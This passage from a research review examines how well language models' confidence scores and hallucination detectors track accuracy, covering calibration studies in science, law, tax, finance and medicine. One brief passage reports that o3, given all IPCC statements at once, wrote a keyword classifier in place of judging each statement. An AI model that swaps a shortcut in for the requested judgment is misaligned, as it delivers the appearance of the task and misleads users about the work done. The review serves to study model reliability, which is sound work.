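The reasoning models fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning, and their final probabilities were as concentrated as those of the instruction-tuned models. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models considered several options and wrote phrases that expressed doubt. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. They also wrote much longer reasoning. (The DeepSeek models here were smaller Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.)

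Müller and colleagues suspect that training explains the split, because the models divide by developer rather than by size or architecture. They call this a hypothesis because they had no access to the training details. The best support comes from Qwen3, whose base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions have the same size and architecture, so any difference between them must come from training or from the reasoning text itself. But the comparison can't show which part of the training matters.

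The results for Magistral are weaker evidence. The model often kept reasoning until it reached the length limit without giving an answer, so the researchers cut its reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence instructing it to respond with the letter it considered most correct. That sentence may itself have concentrated the probability on one letter.

### Four methods on long answers

On the long answers, the models expressed their confidence with a few numbers, mostly high, as they did on medical questions. In the instruction-tuned models, these numbers had no visible relation to accuracy. The reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss on GPQA and SciBench.

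P(True) had a similar problem to the letter probabilities. Several models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, and the scores did not track accuracy. Müller and colleagues describe using the basic form, in which the model sees only its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that form poorly calibrated, so the result is not evidence against the stronger version, which also shows the model solved examples and alternative answers.

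The third method, claim-conditioned probability, tries to separate uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording. Fadeeva and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It works as follows:

1. At each token, take the most likely alternatives to the one the model wrote.
2. Use a second model to sort them into those that preserve the meaning and those that contradict it.
3. Divide the probability of the tokens that preserve the meaning by the combined probability of both groups.
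4. Multiply the results for all the tokens to get a score for the whole answer.

Suppose a model writes that water boils at a "lower" temperature on a mountain. The model gives "lower" a probability of 0.6, "reduced" 0.2 and "higher" 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 goes to words with neither meaning. The score for this token is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.89. The plain token probability is only 0.6 because it leaves out "reduced", which means the same thing here.

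The method failed on long answers because its last step multiplies the scores of all the tokens. Even if every token scored 0.99, an answer of 286 tokens, the average on SVAMP, would score about 0.06, and an answer of 2,403 tokens, the average on GPQA, would score about 0.00000000003. Errors in sorting the alternatives made the scores even less stable. Fadeeva and colleagues designed the method for single claims, and Müller and colleagues extended it to whole answers by multiplication. The result from Müller and colleagues is a good reason not to multiply hundreds of scores together, but it does not show that the method fails on a single claim.

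Answer consistency, measured here as agreement among ten answers, was the only one of the four methods with good calibration. The ten answers disagreed more often on hard question sets such as GPQA than on easy ones, so confidence fell along with accuracy. Müller and colleagues' two example models, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, were well calibrated by this measure on both MMLU and GPQA. Nakkiran and colleagues had earlier found similar calibration, but only for short answers.

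Müller and colleagues excluded semantic entropy from their benchmark because they considered it computationally demanding for individual claims, although Farquhar and colleagues and *Mind the Gap* had both used it on whole answers. They also excluded perplexity because it has no upper limit, but its inverse, the length-normalized probability, always lies between 0 and 1 and would have met their requirement. Their conclusion that combining token probabilities fails on long answers is therefore based only on claim-conditioned probability.

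### How the question format flatters consistency

In the multiple-choice sets, each answer judges one option correct or incorrect. If the ten answers about an option split 7–3, the seven get a score of 0.7 and the three get 0.3. Exactly one of these groups is right, so the accuracy of answers scored 0.3 must equal 1 minus the accuracy of answers scored 0.7. The lower half of the calibration curve therefore mirrors the upper half and adds no new evidence. In a 5–5 split, exactly half of the answers are right, so answers scored 0.5 are perfectly calibrated by definition.

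This symmetry can also produce a high correlation between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the majority were right 75% of the time, whether it won 6–4 or 10–0. The size of the majority would then not help us decide which verdicts to trust. Yet the correlation would be 0.90 if we calculated it as Müller and colleagues do, across the score levels with equal weight for each.

Judging options separately also makes a wrong choice count for less. If a model always picks Venus when the answer is Mercury, its verdicts on those two options are wrong, but it is right to reject Earth and Mars. If a model picked the right option on 80% of questions and one wrong option on the rest, with all ten answers agreeing every time, 90% of its verdicts would be right. Its calibration error would therefore be 0.10, compared with 0.20 on the usual question format.

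The calculation sets are a fairer test because an answer can be any number and a wrong one gets no partial credit. Consistency was well calibrated on these sets too. Agreement and accuracy must still be somewhat related, since at most one of several different answers can be right, but the symmetry no longer determines half of the curve.

### Errors that consistency misses

Müller and colleagues calculated AUROC for all four methods but did not use it to judge them, because their subject was calibration. A user who wants to find individual errors also needs discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If 95% of unanimous answers are right, a confidence of 1.0 is nearly accurate, but the user can't tell from that score which 5% are wrong.

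Shorinwa and colleagues give an example of a unanimous error. They asked GPT-4 what happened to Google in June 2007, and it repeatedly answered that the company had announced Android, which happened in November. They consider consistency a good predictor of accuracy given enough samples, but point out that few researchers have worked out how many are enough.

Drawing more samples would take a lot of compute on hard scientific questions. The reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per answer on GPQA, so ten answers to one prompt take about 42,000 tokens. Judging each of the four options separately raises that to about 168,000 tokens per question.

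### Can models predict how confident experts are?

Scientists also need to know how well the evidence supports a published claim. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to predict them. They use "calibration" to mean agreement with the IPCC's labels, so the test does not measure a model's confidence in its own answers.

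The table gives some of the results. Bias is the average of the predicted label minus the actual label, on a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). A positive bias means the model overestimated the experts' confidence.

| System | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.030 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on other IPCC statements | 53.7% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.066 |
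| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0% | +0.230 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.283 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | −0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | +0.226 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.444 |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% | not reported |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without search, the best language model did worse than RoBERTa-Large, a far smaller model trained on 7,794 labelled statements. Most models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements labelled low or medium confidence.

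The wording of the statements may account for much of the models' success. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 statements at once, it wrote a short program to classify them by keyword instead of judging each one. The program assigned "high" to statements containing "very likely", "medium" to those containing "suggest" and "low" to those containing "unlikely". It used no knowledge of climate science, yet it was right 40.7% of the time, only eight percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

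Lacombe and colleagues attribute the large gain from web search to better access to evidence, and suggest that information matters more than extra reasoning. But the IPCC reports are public, and the experts' label appears in brackets at the end of each statement, so a model that found the original sentence could copy the label. The 89.3% result therefore does not show that search would help a model judge a claim that experts have not yet rated.

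### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning, from none to 24,576. They used the climate statements and 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer in people.

On the climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning and peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget between 64 and 192 tokens. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. On the cancer classifications, accuracy dropped immediately with reasoning, from 66.9% to 62.4%, and was still 62.2% at the largest budget.

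Reasoning also made the model more overconfident. On the climate statements, it overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer classifications, the overestimate rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that longer reasoning consistently makes calibration worse. The early rise in climate accuracy was ten of the 300 statements, which could easily be chance, and the later fall reversed as the budget grew. The largest reported increases in overconfidence occurred at budgets of a few hundred tokens, a tiny part of the range. A limit that low might cut the model's reasoning short, which is a different problem from too much reasoning. The budget test also used only one model.

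Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found a similar effect on models' confidence in their own answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, including GPQA and ARC-Challenge. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Their calibration was poor on graduate-level questions and good on questions that mainly required recalling facts, where high accuracy can hide overconfidence.

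When Mei and colleagues increased the reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the models became more overconfident, most of all on questions they got wrong. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this result, because the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Longer reasoning was also associated with more errors in *Mind the Gap*, but in that study harder questions may have led the models to write more.

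The researchers also tested a second round of reasoning to correct the first. A model reviews the earlier reasoning and answer, then states a new confidence without changing the answer. They wrote three versions of the prompt. The mildest asks the model to reconsider its uncertainty, the next tells it to look for flaws, and the strictest also hides the original confidence score. The more critical review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

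## What has been found in law and finance?

The law and finance evidence considered here is more limited than the medical evidence. It comes from three studies, and only one compares several uncertainty methods. That study left out repeated sampling because of the cost, so it doesn't test whether sample consistency and semantic entropy would do as well on legal and financial questions as they did on clinical exams.

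### Questions about US court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on US federal case law. All four models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They used database records to write questions with known answers, such as which court decided a case, who wrote the majority opinion, and whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision. GPT-4 answered 58% of these questions wrongly, and Llama 2 answered 88% wrongly.

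Token probabilities were not available for three of the models, so the researchers measured confidence by how consistently a model answered. Each model answered once at temperature 0 and ten more times at temperature 1. The confidence score was the share of the ten later answers that matched the first.

| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
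| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Rescaling brought the scores much closer to the models' accuracy, but Llama 2's rescaled scores all fell between 0 and 0.3. Such low scores are realistic for a model that is usually wrong, but they leave almost no answers that a lawyer could accept. Dahl and colleagues did not report AUROC, so we can't tell how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones.

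Some of the low calibration errors are misleading. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of only 0.004 when asked whether district court cases existed, because all the cases were real and it nearly always answered yes. It also answered yes for 97% of the district court cases that the researchers made up. When the prompt included three solved examples, Llama 2 instead answered no for every real case, and its answers agreed almost perfectly, so its ECE was above 0.99.

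The next table gives GPT-4's calibration error by question and court when the prompt included three solved examples. The researchers asked some questions only about the higher courts.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 0.149 | 0.073 | 0.024 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.145 |
| What is its citation? | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
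| Who wrote the opinion? | 0.454 | 0.357 | 0.320 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 0.239 | 0.165 | – |
| When was the case overruled? | 0.377 | – | – |
| Do these two cases agree? | 0.319 | – | – |

Dahl and colleagues conclude that calibration is worse for lower courts and for more complex questions. GPT-4's results fit the first claim only on the question of which court decided the case. That question is trivial for the Supreme Court, because the citation in the prompt names a series that publishes only Supreme Court cases. On every other question asked about more than one level of court, GPT-4's calibration was worst for the Supreme Court. The second claim is also doubtful, because the largest error was on naming the author, which the researchers classed as a simple question.

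GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of the Supreme Court cases and 92% of the district court cases. Because it was overconfident, adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives its average confidence, which was about 65% for the Supreme Court and 40% for the district courts. It was 12 percentage points more accurate on Supreme Court cases but about 25 points more confident. Dahl and colleagues attribute the large errors on this question to the models' tendency to repeat the best-known names.

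GPT-4 gave a wrong citation for 69% of the Supreme Court cases but only 27% of the district court cases. The district court rate was lower because GPT-4 declined to answer for 73% of those cases, not because it knew them better. Nearly every district court citation it did give was wrong.

The two more recent studies tested models on other legal tasks and on calculations from financial data, rather than repeating these questions, so they don't show whether newer models are better calibrated on case law.

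### Confidence scores for reasoning models

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested six open reasoning models with 4 billion to 33 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Magistral Small, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. Each model answered every question once, at temperature 0. After removing failed outputs, the researchers had 347,496 answers, each with its reasoning.

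Most of the methods the researchers compared are trained classifiers. The researchers divided the reasoning into steps, using keywords that suggest a change of direction, such as a correction or a check. They trained each classifier on a model's answers to up to 10,000 questions from ten question sets, then tested it on six different sets with about 52,000 questions. The table gives the results for the main methods, averaged over the six models and six test sets.

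| Method | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Text of the question and reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The same text, divided into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Hidden states of the steps, linked in order | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| GNN-SR-Transformer | Hidden states, linked by how the steps relate in meaning | 0.656 | 0.175 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | Hidden states of the steps, linked in order | 0.653 | 0.150 |
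| SFHS-Conv | Hidden states as a simple sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| GNN-CD | Changes in a probe's confidence between steps | 0.651 | 0.174 |
| TLCC-Conv | Token probabilities, summarized for each step | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | The model's choice from ten phrases | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | A probe on the hidden state of the last step | 0.598 | 0.197 |

ETTIN, a small text classifier with 17 million parameters, had the best discrimination, but its AUROC of 0.672 is still weak. It takes the question and the model's reasoning as input and needs no access to the model's internals. ETTIN-HGA, which is also trained to assess individual reasoning steps, had the best calibration. More complex classifiers did not reliably do better than simple ones.

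Part of the text classifiers' lead may come from unfinished answers. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens, slightly less than the average length of reasoning models' answers on GPQA in tests by Müller and colleagues. If the limit cut off some answers, a classifier could predict that they were wrong by detecting that the text stops early.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' averages give little support for a trade-off between discrimination and calibration. Across the ten methods in the table, those with a higher AUROC mostly had a lower calibration error too. ETTIN-HGA was the best calibrated method and only 0.002 behind ETTIN on AUROC, a gap far smaller than the variation between models. The paper describes a persistent trade-off because no method came first on both measures.

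Better evidence for a trade-off comes from their early experiments, in which choosing settings for AUROC alone often produced poor calibration. They therefore chose each classifier's settings by a combined score:

Score = 0.6 · AUROC + 0.4 · (1 − ECE)

A researcher could avoid this kind of trade-off by choosing the settings with the best AUROC and then rescaling the scores. Stated confidence is also at a disadvantage in the ECE comparison because it was not trained on marked answers.

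### Legal, financial and medical results

The six test sets include one each from law, finance and medicine. LegalBench has 21,167 questions on legal reasoning, FinQA has 1,138 that require calculations from financial reports, and MedMCQA has 6,150 on medicine. The other three, MATH, MMLU-Pro and BBH, cover mathematics and general reasoning. The training questions also included one set from each field: LEXam for law, TAT-QA for finance and MedQA for medicine.

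The classifiers did much worse on LegalBench than on the general questions. For example, SFHS-Conv's average AUROC fell from 0.778 on MMLU-Pro to 0.574 on LegalBench, and TLCC-Conv's fell from 0.760 to 0.581. Stated confidence scored higher than both on LegalBench, at 0.604, although it was one of the weakest methods overall.

Poor transfer from the training questions could explain this. LEXam comes from law exams, and nearly half of the sampled questions were about Swiss law, with most of the rest about international law. LegalBench includes US law, such as the tax code. A classifier trained on LEXam may have learned little that helps with LegalBench, whereas stated confidence doesn't depend on the training questions. The benchmark did not test this explanation, for example by training on part of LegalBench.

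On FinQA, calibration was moderate overall but varied widely between methods, for example with the smallest model, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning.

| Method | FinQA AUROC | FinQA ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | 0.610 | 0.194 |
| ETTIN-HGA | 0.603 | 0.130 |
| SFHS-Conv | 0.574 | 0.158 |
| TLCC-Conv | 0.556 | 0.346 |
| Stated confidence | 0.521 | 0.339 |

Another classifier, GNN-SR-NNConv, had an even lower ECE on these answers, at 0.085, because it classified practically every answer as wrong. Phi-4-mini got only about a quarter of the FinQA questions right, so low scores for every answer were close to the model's accuracy but would not have helped an accountant find the right answers.

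Results were much worse on MedMCQA, where nearly every method was badly calibrated. ETTIN-HGA, the best calibrated method overall, had an average ECE of 0.487, and stated confidence had an average of 0.490. Most methods discriminated only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.51 to 0.53. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that MedMCQA is exceptionally challenging.

A faulty answer key is a more likely explanation. The published figures imply that only about 28% of the MedMCQA answers counted as correct, when guessing would give 25%, and the six models differed little. Yet Martinez's older 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% to 45% on MedMCQA questions mostly chosen because versions of the model disagreed about them. The speech-language pathology questions in *Mind the Gap* showed the same pattern. The benchmark took its questions from MedMCQA's test portion, so the first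 thing to check is whether that portion's correct answers were ever public.

Phi-4-mini answered about a quarter of FinQA questions correctly. The answers are mostly numbers, which a model can rarely guess correctly, so it must have worked out the ones it got right. Its confidence scores could therefore contain some information about which answers were correct, unlike scores tested against a mostly random answer key.

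The MedMCQA results also distort the benchmark's overall averages, because each of the six sets has equal weight. Without MedMCQA, average ECE would fall from 0.148 to about 0.08 for ETTIN-HGA and from 0.279 to about 0.24 for stated confidence. The benchmark's medical results should not count as evidence that these methods fail in medicine until someone has checked the answer key.

### When the facts contradict each other

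All of these tests assume the question has an answer. But clients and documents often supply incomplete or conflicting facts, and a model may calculate an answer anyway. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested this with 91 US tax cases from LegalBench. Each case describes a taxpayer's situation, and the task is to work out how much tax the person owes.

The researchers made two kinds of defective case. In 78 cases, they removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income. In another 108, they added a sentence that contradicted a stated fact about marriage, filing status or dependents. In one of these, Alice and Bob file their taxes separately, but the added sentence says that they file jointly. The models had to return either an amount or, if the facts did not determine the answer, "null".

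The researchers then tested a separate check for contradictions:

1. The model calculates the tax or returns "null".
2. In a separate call, the same model sees the same case and reports whether the facts are sufficient and consistent. It does not calculate anything.
3. If the second call reports a contradiction, the system discards the amount and abstains.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original cases, and the share of defective cases on which it abstained. An answer to an original case counted as right if it was within 10% of the correct amount. The last column is the loss of accuracy on the original cases, in percentage points.

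| Model | Accuracy | Abstained: missing fact | Abstained: contradiction | Abstained: contradiction, with check | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0 |
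| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0.0 |

Of the four most accurate models, Qwen3.7-Plus abstained on 15% of the cases with contradictory facts, and the other three hardly ever abstained. In 63% to 76% of these cases, the four models gave the answer to the original case without indicating a problem. With the check, all six models abstained on 71% to 83% of the contradictory cases. The low accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be partly due to the answer format, which left them no room to write out the calculation.

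A score that measures a model's uncertainty about its answer can miss uncertainty caused by contradictory facts in the question. When a model doesn't know who wrote an opinion, its answers may vary, and the variation is a warning. In the tax case, GPT-5 mini can correctly calculate the amount for separate filing, and it returned $6,621 for both the original and the contradictory version. If it ignores the conflicting sentence every time, repeated answers will agree and their entropy will be zero, even though nobody can know whether it is the right calculation until Alice says how she files.

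Sadowski and Chudziak had each model solve every case three times, and tested whether disagreement between the runs revealed the contradictions. For the four most accurate models, disagreement flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, while the check flagged 75% to 83%. Disagreement also raised more false alarms on the original cases. This was a weak test of sampling because there were only three runs and four of the six models ran at temperature 0. Ten answers at a higher temperature might reveal more.

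Models don't always abstain when a case lacks a number they need for the calculation. In 47% of these cases, Qwen3.7-Plus returned $0, which a tax program could treat as a real result. Sadowski and Chudziak also cite RealFin, a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues, which found that general-purpose models tend to answer financial questions even when a necessary premise is missing.

Models may also accept false premises. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 about dissenting opinions that the named judges had never written, it accepted the premise for 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals court cases. The tax check might miss such errors because it tests for conflicts between facts in the prompt, and a prompt with a single false premise may contain none.

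The check also can't serve as a general test of whether a case is complete. On the original cases, which all had a correct answer, it reported missing facts 80% of the time, often because the descriptions left out details that a strict reader might want. The system worked only because it ignored reports of missing facts and acted on contradictions.

The four most accurate models detected 95% to 97% of the contradictions about filing status and 78% to 83% of those about marriage, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of the missed cases may not be true contradictions. A taxpayer can have a child and no dependents, because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions.

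Half or more of the cases in this experiment were defective, which may be far more than a tax office would see. If 10 of 1,000 cases contained a contradiction, the check would catch about eight at the rates measured for GPT-5 mini, but it would also stop about 54 sound cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would catch about the same number. That model had no false alarms in the study, although 91 original cases are too few to rule out a low false-alarm rate.

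## How well do trained detectors and model judges find medical hallucinations?

Large models find most of the false medical answers in current tests if they are given the source text, and training brings much smaller models to a similar level. Without the source text, most models do poorly, and trained detectors often fail on new question sets and on errors that models make themselves.

The methods compared so far mostly scored a model's confidence in its own answer. A hallucination detector instead labels an answer from any source as true or hallucinated, meaning plausible but false or unsupported. The detector can be a model judge, which is a language model following instructions in a prompt, or a classifier trained on labelled examples. In many tests of these detectors, researchers had a language model write false answers that would be hard to spot.

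### How MedHallu makes its false answers

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, took 10,000 questions and correct answers from PubMedQA and added a false answer to each.

1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, sees the question, the correct answer and the research abstract behind them. It writes a false answer that resembles the correct one and has nearly the same length.
2. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B) each compare the two answers without the abstract and choose the more accurate one.
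3. The false answer counts as hard if it fools all three models, medium if it fools two and easy if it fools one.
4. Another model checks that the two answers differ in meaning.
5. If the false answer fools nobody or fails the check, the system revises or replaces it. After five failed attempts, it keeps the version closest to the correct answer and labels it easy.

The difficulty levels therefore measure what fools language models, which may not be what fools doctors.

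A "hallucinated" answer in this test can be true. About 76% of the answers are categorized as misinterpretation of the question. In the paper's example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C helps patients survive sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. Another category is incomplete information. Its example question is how penicillin treats strep throat, and the answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria." One judge detected 54% of the incomplete answers and 77% of those with fabricated evidence, perhaps because an incomplete answer may contain nothing false.

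### Scores on MedHallu

The judges saw a question with one answer and decided whether the answer was hallucinated. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that flags every answer has a recall of 1. If half of the answers are hallucinated, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.667, although it hasn't distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones. The table gives results for nine of the 14 models.

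| Model | F1 | Precision | F1, hard answers | F1 with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.625 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.691 | 0.483 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.772 | 0.446 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.676 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.522 | 0.791 | 0.372 | 0.797 |
| UltraMedical 8B (medical) | 0.619 | 0.657 | 0.524 | 0.773 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 0.570 | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.648 |
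| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.483 | 0.424 |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 0.416 | 0.829 | 0.264 | 0.797 |

Without the abstract, GPT-4o is the only one of the 14 models with a higher F1 than flagging every answer would give. Models with a low F1 can still behave quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B was correct on 79% of the answers it flagged, but it flagged only 39% of the hallucinated ones. Qwen2.5-3B flagged about 78% of the hallucinated answers, but its precision of 0.495 is no better than chance, so it could not tell them from the correct ones. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless cite its relatively high F1 as evidence that small models can outperform larger ones at this task.

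They also conclude that general models detect hallucinations better than medical ones. Without the abstract, both groups average well below 0.667, so the comparison means little. With the abstract, the reported averages are 0.784 for general models and 0.660 for medical ones, but two weak medical models cause most of the gap. UltraMedical, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.773, compared with 0.797 for Llama 3.1 8B itself.

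Supplying the abstract helped every model except OpenBioLLM. It also makes the task much easier, because the abstract contains the evidence for the correct answer and the judge only has to compare two texts, whereas a hospital would first have to find the right source.

In another test, the judges could answer "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.762, and it judged 28%. UltraMedical's F1 fell from 0.619 to 0.585, even though it judged only 70%.

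GPT-4o mini's F1 rose from 0.607 to 0.666 while it still judged 98% of the answers, so its gain did not come from skipping difficult cases. Because its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668, it must have flagged many more answers. The extra option in the prompt seems to have changed how it judged the answers it didn't skip.

### How MedHal trains detectors

Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset, *MedHal*, so that researchers could train detectors as well as test them. They converted several kinds of medical data into 828,974 true or false statements, most of them with a source text.

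| Original task | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The question and correct option, as a sentence | The question and a wrong option, as a sentence |
| Facts from clinical notes | A detail from the patient's record, such as age | The same kind of detail from another patient's record |
| Inference from clinical notes | A conclusion that follows from the note | A conclusion that contradicts the note |
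| Summaries of research papers | The genuine summary or a sentence from it | A summary with one sentence changed to contradict the paper |

For example, an exam question about the most common drug for type 2 diabetes becomes "Metformin is most commonly used as treatment for type 2 diabetes." Llama 3.3 70B wrote most of the new text and then checked it. Lamarche and colleagues removed statements where the model's verdict did not match the label.

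The performance measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 for false statements and the F1 for true ones. A detector that always gives the same label scores 0.33 on balanced data.

| Model | Before training on MedHal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| MedLlama3 8B (medical) | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| HallOumi 8B (built to check claims) | 0.37 | 0.90 |
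| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | not trained |

After training, Llama 3 8B performed slightly better than an untrained model almost nine times its size. Much of HallOumi's 53-point gain probably came from adapting to the format, because it labelled almost every statement as true before training.

A score of 0.90 may be close to the highest this test can measure. Two doctoral students in medical fields, both co-authors, checked 400 statements and accepted 86% and 96% of the labels, so they rejected about 9% on average. If that share of the labels is wrong, even a perfect detector's answers would differ from the labels about 9% of the time.

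### Does a trained detector work on other question sets?

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to detect hallucinations using MedHallu and a general set of false answers. The model's accuracy on MedHallu rose from 56.6% to 78.2%, slightly above GPT-4o's 77.2%. Its accuracy on a different hallucination test, which like MedHallu is based on PubMedQA, rose only from 55.2% to 57.7%.

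This difference may arise because the detector learned to recognize how MedHallu's false answers are written. One language model wrote them all, whereas the correct answers come from research abstracts written by people. A detector that recognized the model's style would do well on MedHallu without checking the facts. The subject matter can't explain the difference, because both tests draw on the same biomedical questions.

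The same problem can affect detectors that use a model's internal activations. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained accuracy probes on four open models. Each probe uses the activations of one layer at about the point where the model begins its answer. Phillips and colleagues recommended combining accuracy probes with semantic entropy.

The table gives the AUROC for BioMistral 7B when the researchers trained a probe on one question set and tested it on each of the four. One of the PubMedQA sets has labels from experts, and the other has labels generated automatically.

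| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.722 | 0.614 | 0.632 | 0.491 |
| MedQA | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.499 | 0.474 | 0.954 | 0.737 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.539 | 0.494 | 0.764 | 0.868 |

The probe trained on MedMCQA scored 0.722 on that set but was at chance on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions. Transfer worked better between sets with the same format, such as the two PubMedQA sets, so a probe may learn signs of error that exist only in one format. For example, if a model rarely answers "maybe", a probe could do well on PubMedQA by recognizing questions with inconclusive evidence, but this would not help on exam questions with four options.

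Probes transferred better on Llama 3.1 8B, the general model in the study. The probe trained on MedMCQA scored 0.859 on MedMCQA, 0.762 on MedQA and 0.630 on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions. So some of what a probe learns can carry over, at least between exams.

### Scores that reflect the question set

The main results in Vankadaru and colleagues' study combine all four question sets, which makes the probes look better than they are. BioMistral got 61% of the MedMCQA questions wrong but only 4.5% of the automatically labelled PubMedQA questions. A probe can therefore separate many right answers from wrong ones just by detecting which set a question came from.

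A rule could use the error rate of each question set as the risk score for every answer in that set, ignoring everything else. The published error rates show how well this rule would perform.

| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC from the question set alone |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.67 |

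The probe adds almost nothing for PMC-LLaMA and little for Meditron. PMC-LLaMA's probes scored only 0.600 and 0.586 within MedMCQA and MedQA, where this shortcut isn't available. Llama's probe adds much more, which fits its better results on individual datasets.

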